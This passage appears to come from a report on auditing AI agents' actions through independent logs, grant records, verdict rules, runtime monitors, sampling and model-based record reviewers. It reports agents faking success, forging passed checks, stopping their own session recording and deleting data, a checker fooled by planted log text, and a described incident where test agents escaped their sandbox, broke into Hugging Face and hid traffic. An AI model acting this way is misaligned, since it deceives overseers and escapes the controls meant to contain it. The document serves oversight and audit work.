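All the tests involved short coding tasks and a single operator. An agent that works for weeks, or mostly through remote services, would produce different records and perhaps different false alarms. The method should also work for email, where the gateway log is easier to compare than model traffic because each entry has a recipient and an attachment hash.

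### When the operator controls both records

A second writer protects against a faulty or dishonest harness, but the operator often controls that writer too. In the main *Hearsay* runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, any of the five harnesses could have added entries to the ledger, although none did. *Hearsay* closed this gap for the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. The harness could reach the model only through the proxy and could not write to the proxy's part of the ledger, and no connection by another route succeeded. The database's owner could still have disabled its protections and deleted entries, so the main results assume an honest operator.

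The model provider's copies make part of that assumption unnecessary. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The comparison gave the same findings when they used the provider's copies instead of the ledger's. If the operator had changed a model reply in both the harness record and the ledger, the change would have shown up as a mismatch with the provider's copy.

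This worked less well for the two harnesses added later, which receive the model's replies in a continuous stream. The provider returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316, or about three-quarters. All of these copies matched, but the remaining calls had no outside confirmation. The provider's copies also don't cover programs, files or emails, so they can't replace the other records.

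The firm could reduce its own control over the record by having different teams run the agent and the gateway, and by regularly sending checkpoints of the gateway log to its customer. It should also ask its model provider how long requests are stored and whether an auditor can obtain them. Dai and colleagues collected their copies within 24 hours of each call, but an auditor who first asks in July may find that the provider has already deleted the requests from March.

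## Reaching a verdict on a claim

An auditor who has the harness log, the grant log and the gateway's delivery log still needs a rule for turning them into a verdict. Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
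- The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope and that each action complied.
- In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

With the meaning of "covers" written out, the formula for the March claim becomes:

∀e ∈ E, ∃g ∈ G: recipient(g) = recipient(e), hash(e) ∈ hashes(g), approved(g) < sent(e)

E is again the set of emails in scope, and G is the set of grants that a signed-in person approved.

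An auditor needs only one matching grant to show that an email complied, but needs all of G to show that an email didn't. To show that every email complied, the auditor needs all of E, which the gateway's log is meant to provide.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues constructed their case for teaching, and it takes the March claim through five states of evidence.

In the first state, the auditor has only the configuration, which records no emails, so the claim is undecidable.

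The second state adds the records of tx-19, the email to the outside lawyer on 4 March. The harness, the authorization server and the gateway each wrote a record, and the recipient and attachment hash match in all three. The server logged Alvarez's approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery, and the access token was valid when the email went out. This email complied with P-7, but the claim remains undecidable until the auditor has matched every other March delivery to a grant.

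The third state concerns tx-23, the email to press@example.net on 6 March. The gateway logged the delivery, and the harness's own entry confirms that the agent sent it. The email has a logged click but no grant. If the grant log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant, the email violated P-7 and the claim is contradicted, however many other emails complied. The finding is narrow, though, because Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email.

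In the fourth state, the harness's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks a correlation identifier, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. No surviving record contains a grant, but the destroyed log might have. The verdict is undecidable for the email, and also for the claim if this is the only problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that reporting a violation here would be an error.

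The lost hour might also have contained a grant for any later email, because people can approve documents well in advance. The finding about tx-23 holds only if the lost hour came after that email, or if a grant from that hour would have expired before the agent sent it.

In the fifth state, a signed, hash-chained harness log passes every check but lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log has four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a colleague may have used the same account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, so the agent violated P-7 if it sent the email, but the claim doesn't cover the email if a colleague sent it. The email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows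 who sent it. Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable too.

With all of this evidence together, the March claim is contradicted because of tx-23, and two emails remain open.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real cases. Their suggested test would start with complete records that contain known violations. The testers would then delete fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign the shortened harness log. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of "contradicted", and measure how long each check takes.

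### Why one exception is enough

The rule makes a claim much easier to contradict than to support. Zhao and colleagues prove that this follows from what records can establish. In their proofs, a history is everything that happened in March together with the records it left. A rule is sound if it uses only the records and never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

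The central step is short:

1. Suppose two histories leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other.
2. The rule reads only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong for one history and "contradicted" for the other, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

The proofs about unrecorded emails, logged clicks and signed logs all use this step. In each case, the records the auditor can rely on could be the same even if the claim were false, so the auditor can't support the claim.

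For tx-23, no such pair of histories exists. The email left the firm in every history that fits the records. The grant log is complete and contains no grant that covered the email, so the claim is false in all of these histories, regardless of gaps in the records of other emails.

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, uses a similar definition for systems of several agents. Let W(R) be the set of all histories that fit the records R. A violation is established if it occurs in every history in W(R), ruled out if it occurs in none, and otherwise unknown. If someone removes records and leaves a smaller set R′, more histories will fit, or at least no fewer:

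R′ ⊆ R ⇒ W(R) ⊆ W(R′)

Removing records can therefore change a definite verdict to unknown but can't reverse it. This holds only if whoever removes the records stops claiming the log is complete. If the firm deleted the grant for tx-19 and still presented the grant log as complete, the verdict on that email would change from compliance to violation.

Han also found that a good outcome is poor evidence that a system followed its rules. In 72 runs, Han broke the rule on which reports the agents could use and how much weight each had, and the agents still gave the right answer in 43 of them. Similarly, even if every document reached the right lawyer for a month, that wouldn't show that anyone had approved the emails.

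### When an assumption fails

The proofs depend on assumptions that a real firm may not meet. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never record an action that didn't happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter those records. Finally, they treat an approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own.

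| What goes wrong | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway misses an email | It fails to log an unapproved delivery | The auditor supports a false claim |
| The authorization server misses a grant | It issues a grant but doesn't write the entry | The auditor reports a violation that didn't happen |
| The harness records an action that didn't happen | It logs a failed attempt as sent | The auditor reports a violation if no other record corrects the entry |
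| A clock is wrong | An approval appears earlier or later than it was | An error in either direction |
| The identity team helps to hide a violation | It adds a backdated grant for tx-23 | The auditor treats an unapproved email as compliant |

A clock error of a few seconds could change the verdict on tx-19, because the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery only four seconds later, at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared at 10:02:16, after the delivery, and a compliant email would have looked like a violation. If the clock had been five seconds slow, an approval given at 10:02:18 would have appeared at 10:02:13, and an email delivered before it was approved would have looked compliant.

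Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019) acknowledge this limit in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, where they note that their checking software's conclusions might be valid only for the timestamps it receives. The firm could avoid most of the problem by having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, which Zhao and colleagues recommend as a next step. The firm would then no longer need to compare two clocks to establish the order of events.

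Collusion is harder to deal with. In the constructed case, three different teams run the agent, the authorization server and the gateway, but they all work for the same firm, and one manager might be able to instruct them all. A checkpoint held outside the firm would expose a grant that someone added later, but not one that the identity team created under Alvarez's account before the email went out, because the server would have logged that grant at the right time. To guard against this, the auditor would need evidence from outside the firm or an approval method that the identity team can't operate on someone else's behalf.

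### Checking the rule by machine

One person could match 400 emails to grants by hand, but checking an agent that takes thousands of actions a day requires software. Such software exists for other kinds of logs. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, a program that takes a rule written in temporal logic and a timestamped log, then lists every violation. In a study with Google, its developers used it to check logs with more than 26 billion events.

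For the March claim, the auditor could ask for emails that break the rule:

sent(e, r, h) AND NOT ONCE approved(r, h)

Here e is the email, r the recipient and h the attachment's hash. ONCE means "at some time up to now". The combined log below uses shortened, invented hashes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March, 10:02:11 | approved(counsel@lawfirm.example, 4b7e) |
| 4 March, 10:02:15 | sent(tx-19, counsel@lawfirm.example, 4b7e) |
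| 6 March, 15:40:05 | sent(tx-23, press@example.net, 41ab) |

The program keeps a list of approved pairs of recipient and hash. It finds the pair for tx-19 on the list but not the pair for tx-23, so it reports the tx-23 email. ONCE also accepts an approval logged at the same moment as the email, but P-7 requires the approval to come first, so the auditor should set a minimum interval between the two.

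A lost log causes a more serious problem, because under the logic that Basin, Krstić and colleagues set out in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, an event that isn't in the log counts as one that didn't happen. If the auditor added tx-31 to the example, the program would report a violation, even though the grant may have happened during the lost hour.

The 2019 work on out-of-order streams avoids this error by adding "unknown" as a third truth value. "False and unknown" is false, because nothing learned later could make both parts true. "True and unknown" is unknown. Applied to the three emails, this gives:

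tx-19 and tx-23 and tx-31 = true and false and unknown = false

Without tx-23, the result would be "true and unknown", which is unknown. The logic therefore produces the same verdicts as the decision rule, "contradicted" with tx-23 and "undecidable" without it. Filling a gap can change "unknown" to "true" or "false", but it never changes a result that was already "true" or "false".

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, take this further with a procedure that returns the part of a rule it couldn't check. They designed it for privacy law, including rules similar to P-7. One of their examples lets a hospital send a patient's health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or after the patient has consented. They describe four reasons why a log may not settle a rule, and each has a counterpart at the firm:

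- The rule needs human judgment, for example on whether a document is confidential.
- The rule concerns the future, such as a reply that is due within 30 days.
- The information is in another system's log, such as the grant log when the auditor has only the harness log.
- Past events are missing from the log, as in the lost hour.

Suppose an auditor runs the procedure on tx-19 and tx-31 only. The condition for tx-19 is true, so it drops out. Two conditions remain:

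1. A grant approved before tx-31 went out covers its recipient and attachment.
2. Every email in scope other than tx-19 and tx-31 has a covering grant.

If the IT department finds a backup of the lost hour, the auditor can run the procedure again on the remaining conditions, and the backup may settle the first of them. The second will remain unsettled because another email could still turn up. To settle it, someone has to establish that the gateway's log is complete, and checking the listed emails cannot show that.

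Garg and colleagues prove that their procedure always finishes and that the remaining conditions are equivalent to the original rule on any later, fuller version of the log. They estimate that software could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 disclosure clauses in the US health privacy rule, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the published version, reports that in tests on simulated logs the program was fast enough for practical use.

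Logs from AI agents have so far contained little information that such tools can use. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) ran MonPoly and similar checks on collections of recorded agent runs that researchers use to study attacks. Its five general rules required an approval or similar step before risky actions such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. In one collection, AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70%) but also 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29%).

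The rate of false alarms was high because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. Without approvals in the records, the rules flagged risky actions regardless of what came before, and a simple keyword search would have done the same. The runs also had no timestamps.

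Approvals do appear when the set-up allows for them. In τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before it changes a booking or an order, Kekatos and colleagues found the user's permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52%). These permissions were messages in a conversation, so they wouldn't count as grants under P-7.

The researchers also showed that an attacker can cause the checking software to reach a wrong verdict by planting text in the log. They wrote a rule that flags payments to anyone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. They then planted one line formatted like an account entry, and 94% of the 403 payments that the rule had flagged passed as legitimate. This stopped working when they changed the rule to accept only data returned by a lookup the agent had made, and the rule still caught as many attacks as before. For the March claim, the software should take approvals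 only from the authorization server's log and ignore any text in the harness log that looks like an approval.

An operator might instead ask an AI model to read the records and give a verdict. Han tried this with a DeepSeek model. When Han removed the decisive records and gave the model only a general description of the possible violations, it still gave a firm verdict in 576 of 768 cases (75%). When the prompt also stated which evidence each verdict required, it did so in 53 of 533 cases (10%). The improvement is plausible but uncertain, because the model returned usable answers for only 78% of all the cases it received with the fuller prompt. Han treats the comparison as inconclusive. Ordinary software is safer for checking rules that depend only on recorded fields.

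### What a sample can establish

Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside, but auditors often use it when they can't check everything. Suppose an agent sent many thousands of emails, the auditor picks 300 at random from the gateway's log, and all 300 have valid grants. If 1% of all the emails had lacked a grant, the chance of finding none of them would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below about 1%. This doesn't establish that every email was approved, since a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 unapproved emails out of 10,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 emails and find no exceptions.

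The same problem arises with smaller numbers. If the document agent sent 400 emails in March and the auditor checked 300, a single unapproved email would have a one in four chance of being among the 100 left unchecked.

One exception in a sample is enough to contradict the March claim, but a sample with no exceptions can't support it. A sample could support a different claim, such as "at least 99% of these emails met P-7", if the parties agreed on that wording and a confidence level before the check.

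An undecidable email in the sample can't count as a pass. If two of the 300 emails had no surviving grant record, the cautious approach would be to count both as exceptions, which would raise the upper limit on the exception rate from about 1% to about 2.1%.

Software can easily match every email to the grant log, so sampling is more useful for questions that a person has to answer. For example, an auditor could read a sample of 300 attachments to estimate how often the agent sent a document about the wrong client.

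### Writing up the finding

A one-word verdict would hide most of what the auditor learned about March. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report an undecidable result together with the record that would have settled it, and to report a lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. A finding on the constructed case might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Every email with an attachment that the document agent sent outside example-firm.com from 1 to 31 March 2026, UTC, met P-7, version 3 |
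| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Basis | The agent sent tx-23 to press@example.net, and the authorization server's log contains no grant that covers it |
| Condition | The grant log is complete for the period in which a grant for tx-23 could have existed |
| Undecidable: tx-31 | The authorization server's log for the lost hour would settle it |
| Undecidable: fourth email | A gateway record of the program that sent it would show whether the claim covers it |
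| Record-keeping | A migration destroyed one hour of the grant log; the harness omitted a correlation identifier; nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of the harness log |
| Outside the verdict | What Alvarez understood or intended; legal responsibility |

The condition belongs in the finding because the verdict depends on it. If someone later discovered another gap in the grant log, a reader could see that the finding about tx-23 was in doubt. The report should also state how many emails complied, how many violated the policy and how many remained undecidable. "Contradicted" could mean that one email in 400 violated the policy or that 200 did, and a customer would probably respond differently to each.

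Auditors should keep undecidable results separate from passes. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes a similar audit of how systems decide that two records refer to the same thing, warns that combining them would make a system that nobody could examine look compliant. The paper says such results often come from privacy, security or trade-secret restrictions. An operator may be entitled to withhold its grant log for one of these reasons, but if it does, it can't describe the claim as supported.

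The third verdict gives a dishonest operator a reason to destroy records. If the firm had destroyed its grant log for early March before the auditor arrived, tx-23 would have been undecidable, which looks much better for the firm than "contradicted". But if auditors treated every missing record as a violation, they would accuse firms of sending unapproved emails because a disk had failed. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear this uncertainty.

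One solution is for the firm to make a second claim, that it kept a complete grant log for the period. The lost hour would contradict that claim whatever happened to tx-31. The firm and its customer could also agree in advance on the consequences of an undecidable verdict, such as a repeat audit at the firm's expense or a right to end the contract. The firm would then have a reason to protect its logs, and the auditor wouldn't have to report a violation that the records don't establish.

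## What human and model readers can tell from a record

Software can match emails to grants, but it can't settle a claim such as "the agent disclosed no identifying information in March", because no log has a field for that. Someone has to open each attachment and judge whether it identifies a client. A firm with 400 documents a month may want to give that job to an AI model. An auditor also needs a reader, human or model, for questions that remain after the verdict, such as why the agent emailed press@example.net. Dai and colleagues measured how reliable such readers are, using the coding-agent records from their tests of an outside ledger.

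### Naming the fault

Three AI models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, acted as examiners. For each run, an examiner received the harness's record and, from outside the harness, the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. Each examiner saw one run at a time. It had to list the agent's steps, name the fault the agent was working on, state whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages behind each answer.

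With the records, the examiners named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17%, 14% and 3% when they had only the final code. Five human volunteers each read one record per task, and the majority named the fault in 11 of 14. The examiners' exact percentages depend on who does the marking. Three AI graders marked the answers against a key and the majority decided, but the strictest grader alone would have given the examiners 72%, 49% and 59%.

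The examiners were much worse at listing what the agent did. A typical list covered only 33% to 40% of the agent's actions on the task's files, although it included few invented actions. An auditor who asked a model to list the external emails in a long record might therefore get an accurate list that leaves out more than half of them, so the gateway log is a better source.

### Who wrote the evidence they cited

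Software searched the material for every quoted passage and labelled each one it found by author, using fixed rules for each record format. A passage it found counted as corroborated unless it was narration (the agent's own words), so tool output recorded by the harness counted too. In one record, a tool message showing that a test file is unchanged is followed by an agent message that begins "All checks pass". A quotation from the tool message counts as corroborated, but one from the agent's message doesn't.

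The examiners labelled their own citations in the same way, so Dai and colleagues could compare the two sets of labels.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated, according to the examiner | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Corroborated, according to the software | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Overstatement | 18 points | 55 points | 46 points |
| From outside the harness | 22% | 16% | 16% |
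| Quotation not found in the material | 4% | 7% | 15% |

Gemini described nearly all of its evidence as corroborated, although more than half of it was either the agent's own words or couldn't be found. The researchers predicted that Claude's overstatement would be at least 10 points on the later GPT-5.5 runs, and it was 30 points.

The software's labels seem sound. Five people checked 100 citations and agreed with 82 of the labels. They thought seven labels were too generous and one was too strict. For the other ten, they couldn't find a passage that the software had located.

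The share from outside the harness is low partly because the design included only two items of outside material, the test output and the code changes. These help establish what the fault was and how the code ended up. The examiners had only the harness's own record of everything in between.

### Noticing an altered record

For the third question, each reader saw 115 original records and 115 copies, each with one careful change. No reader saw an original and its copy together. Twenty volunteers did the same task. Three of them judged each record, and the majority decided.

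| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean records flagged | Omissions noticed | Changed entries noticed | Additions noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini flagged the most altered copies, but it also flagged two in five clean records. Claude's results are more useful but still weak when tampering is rare. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about five of them and about 51 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one in eleven of its flags would be correct. Claude noticed larger changes no more often than small ones.

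The wording of the question also affects whether Claude flags a false record. In 14 of the runs where the researchers made the aider harness falsify its record, the record ended with an invented statement that the tests had passed. When they asked Claude only what had happened, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report all 14 times. It flagged nine when they asked whether anyone had altered the record after the run, and all 14 when they asked whether the record was a faithful account.

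Asking the models directly whether a record was faithful didn't help them detect omissions. Claude called seven of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (eight of 14).

### Why the outside ledger hardly helped readers

In the main runs, giving examiners the outside ledger alongside the record changed how often they named the fault by no more than about two percentage points.

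Their evidence hardly improved either. With the ledger, the share of Claude's citations from outside the harness rose by 12.4 points, but the share from tool output that the harness had filed fell by 7.1, so the corroborated share rose by only 5.3. For the other two examiners, the corroborated share fell slightly. They had mostly replaced one kind of corroborated citation with another.

Much of what they quoted from the ledger was also the agent's own words. A ledger can show that the document agent wrote "I checked the recipient with Alvarez", but not that the agent did check.

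Dai and colleagues didn't ask the examiners to look for alterations using the ledger, so readers might do better with it. But software already finds most alterations by comparing the two accounts, so there is little reason to give the task to a reader.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After a failure, an operator usually wants to know which step caused it. Researchers define the responsible step as the earliest error whose correction would have let the task succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking that included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, the responsible step, another agent overlooked that film when it compared the rankings, so at step 19 the team answered five instead of six.

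*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs from failed runs in which people had marked the step that caused the failure. The best of the paper's three methods found that step in 14.2% of cases. Shah and Kathrotia still cite this figure, but it is out of date.

| Test | Best exact-step score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 14.2% | Best of the original three |
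| Who&When, shorter logs | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra with a simple prompt |
| Who&When, longer logs | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 with a simple prompt |
| Who&When, all logs | 52.7% | DeFA |
| Who&When, logs of 33 to 130 steps | 17.2% | DeFA |
| TRAVERSE, software tasks | 26.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| TRAVERSE, computer-use tasks | 32.3% | GPT-5.5 |

The simple-prompt results come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages suggest they tested only 28 of the longer logs, in which case one log changes a score by 3.6 points. DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces errors along those links. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also trace how errors spread. With GPT-4o, a much older model,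 they reached 50.0% on the shorter logs and 32.8% on the longer ones, so the method matters as well as the model.

DeFA scored 80.3% on part of a newer collection, Who&When Pro, but researchers had planted the errors in it, and simple prompts already scored about 70%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRAVERSE, which is built from mistakes that agents made on their own in runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs, and came within three steps of it in about half.

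The models were better at recognising that a run had failed, but each either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failed runs.

A supplier's accuracy figure also needs to be compared with that of a simple method. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI agents doing science, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first tool call. A program that always picked that call would score 68.1% at locating first errors without reading any of the records.

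Models may have more of the relevant information than their answers suggest. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the responsible step in 48% of the shorter logs, whereas the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. But the classifier had learned from logs with marked errors, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from information already in the model. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an auditor will rarely have.

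For now, the step a model picks as the mistake is a reasonable place to start reading. If the actual mistake is within three steps of it, a person has to read at most seven steps to find it, and otherwise has to read further.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that helps people check an agent's report claim by claim. The tool runs beside a coding agent and copies the session's transcript; it is not an outside ledger like the one in Dai and colleagues' study. Ordinary software divides the transcript into records, and an AI model then groups these into pieces of work and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the file, command or test behind it.

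In one of two example sessions, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library for networks of connected points, and its first tests passed. It then looked at how the library's existing functions handled a point that isn't in the network, changed the new function and added another test. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, while the links showed which test covered each behaviour. For the document agent, a reviewer could look for support for "I checked the recipient with Alvarez" and might find no exchange with Alvarez.

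The two sessions illustrate the idea but don't test it. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors with the tool, whether they work faster, or how often the links are right. They acknowledge that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A missing link might mean either that the agent had no evidence or that the linking model overlooked it. The tool also relies on the transcript from the agent's own software, so a false entry could get convincing links.

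### The agent's account of its own actions

An agent's account of its work can be wrong because the agent never noticed its mistake. In the TRAVERSE study, this happened in 38.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. An auditor who relied on the final message in one of these runs wouldn't learn of the mistake.

Other accounts are false because the agent faked success. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passed check, most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic test. They also identified 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data, some in runs that passed their tests. In one such run, the agent stopped the process recording its session. In 97% of the 65 cases the agent acknowledged no risk, so a search for warnings in its messages would have missed nearly all of them. A keyword scan missed 77% of the actions,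 which is a good reason to have someone read the whole record.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things the final message leaves out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began to examine its agents' written reasoning much more closely after they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It also increased its monitoring of their tool use and actions.

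That second kind of monitoring matters because training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them but continue taking them.

If the document agent's reasoning includes "approval will take too long, so I'll use the other route", an auditor has a strong lead and should check the other route's records. The auditor learns very little from the absence of such a statement, especially without knowing how the provider trained the model. The record may also contain no reasoning. In Dai and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 produced only tool calls when it ran under SWE-agent, so none of the 28 records included any explanation.

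### A procedure for questions that need a reader

These results suggest giving readers narrow questions and leaving everything else to software. For the claim that the agent disclosed no identifying information in March, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone reads a document, the firm and the auditor define "identifying information". They might include names, addresses, case numbers, and combinations of details that point to one person.
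2. Software lists the external emails from the gateway's log and retrieves each attachment by its hash. The reader then judges the file that left the firm, and not the agent's summary of it. If a file no longer exists, that email is undecidable.
3. The reader answers one question about each file: "Does this identify a person, and in which passage?"
4. Software confirms that each quoted passage is in the file. If it isn't, the answer doesn't count.
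5. A second reader works separately, and a third settles disagreements. Rahman and colleagues labelled their runs this way and discarded the few that remained unresolved. An auditor should report such cases as undecidable.
6. The auditor mixes in test documents that are known to contain identifying information, to measure how much the readers miss.

A single confirmed passage contradicts the claim, and anyone with access to the file can check it. Finding no such passage is weaker evidence for the claim, because a reader can miss one. Suppose a reader finds 18 of 20 test documents. If one real document in March identified a client, the reader would have about a 10% chance of missing it. Two readers would have about a 1% chance of both missing it if their errors were independent, but they may well overlook the same things. The auditor should therefore report the miss rate with the result. The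 claim counts as supported only if the parties agreed beforehand on a miss rate they would accept.

A document can also contain text designed to mislead an AI reader. Shah and Kathrotia describe designs in which the model only extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. They recommend keeping the model's prompt and output so that an auditor can inspect the check.

| Question | Who should answer | Evidence to require |
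|---|---|---|
| Which emails left the firm? | Software | The gateway's entries |
| Did a person approve this email? | Software | A grant with the same recipient and attachment hash |
| Did the harness omit, change or add anything? | Software | A comparison with an independent record, in both directions |
| Does this attachment identify someone? | Two readers | A passage from the file that left the firm |
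| Does the agent claim anything the record doesn't back up? | A reader, asked directly | The agent's statement and the tool result that should support it |
| Where did the run go wrong? | A reader, as a lead | The step, with the tool output before and after it |
| Why did the agent do this? | A reader | Quotations labelled by author |

The last question is the most likely to leave a reader with only the agent's own account. If a reader asks why the agent emailed press@example.net and finds only the agent's sentence "Alvarez asked me to send this to the press", the finding should read "the agent wrote that Alvarez asked for this, and no record from outside the harness confirms it".

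## Reconstructing actions when records are missing

After an incident, an investigator usually has to work out what the agent did from incomplete records. Someone may report the problem weeks late, when some records have been lost, and others may never have existed. The investigator also rarely has an agreed claim to check.

One of the best-documented cases is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software, to measure its models' hacking ability. Agents running on two of the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies investigated. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior.

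These investigations used different records and sometimes reached different answers. They illustrate most of a procedure that any operator could follow:

1. Stop automatic deletion and copy the logs before anyone repairs a system.
2. List everyone and everything that could have written a record of the event, including outside parties.
3. Work out how far each system's clock was off, and convert all times to UTC.
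4. Join the records by correlation identifier, or by several matching values if there isn't one.
5. Mark each gap, with its period and, if possible, its size.
6. Word each finding no more strongly than its records allow.

### Preserving evidence before repairs

Preserving evidence often conflicts with repairing a compromised system, because rebuilding the system can destroy the evidence on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's responders found an outside storage account that its agents had used, and they preserved the files as well as taking them down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files, which helped connect the agents to an intrusion that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. If the responders had deleted the files without preserving them, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

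Delay also weakens evidence. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents are unlikely to have materially altered the messages, but that this could not be ruled out.

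Suppose someone at press@example.net first contacts the document agent's firm on 2 June about the 6 March email. If the mail service keeps delivery records for 90 days, the firm has until 4 June to export them. The firm should also ask its model provider to keep the agent's requests and replies, because it can't stop the provider's servers from deleting them.

### The records behind the 17,600 actions

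| Record | Origin | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs on an outside machine | A rented computing environment that the agents had taken over | Hugging Face retrieved only some of them |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face's own systems | The agents had encoded much of their traffic |
| Message board | An internal service that OpenAI ran | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | OpenAI's test runs | Most lack a little activity, and about 7% contain faked tool calls |

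Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the attack on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs on the outside machine and matched them with its own platform logs.

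The total number of actions may therefore be higher. Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described more than 17,000 events as the "full attacker action log". The later wording is better because it makes clear that the count depends on which records survived.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so the figure is also a poor measure of damage. The length of the incident depends on what one counts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half.

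A simple search can also miss evidence that is in a log. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that a plain scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Hugging Face recovered four times as many once it could decode the agents' traffic. An investigator who reports finding nothing should therefore describe how the search worked.

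### Linking the intrusion to OpenAI

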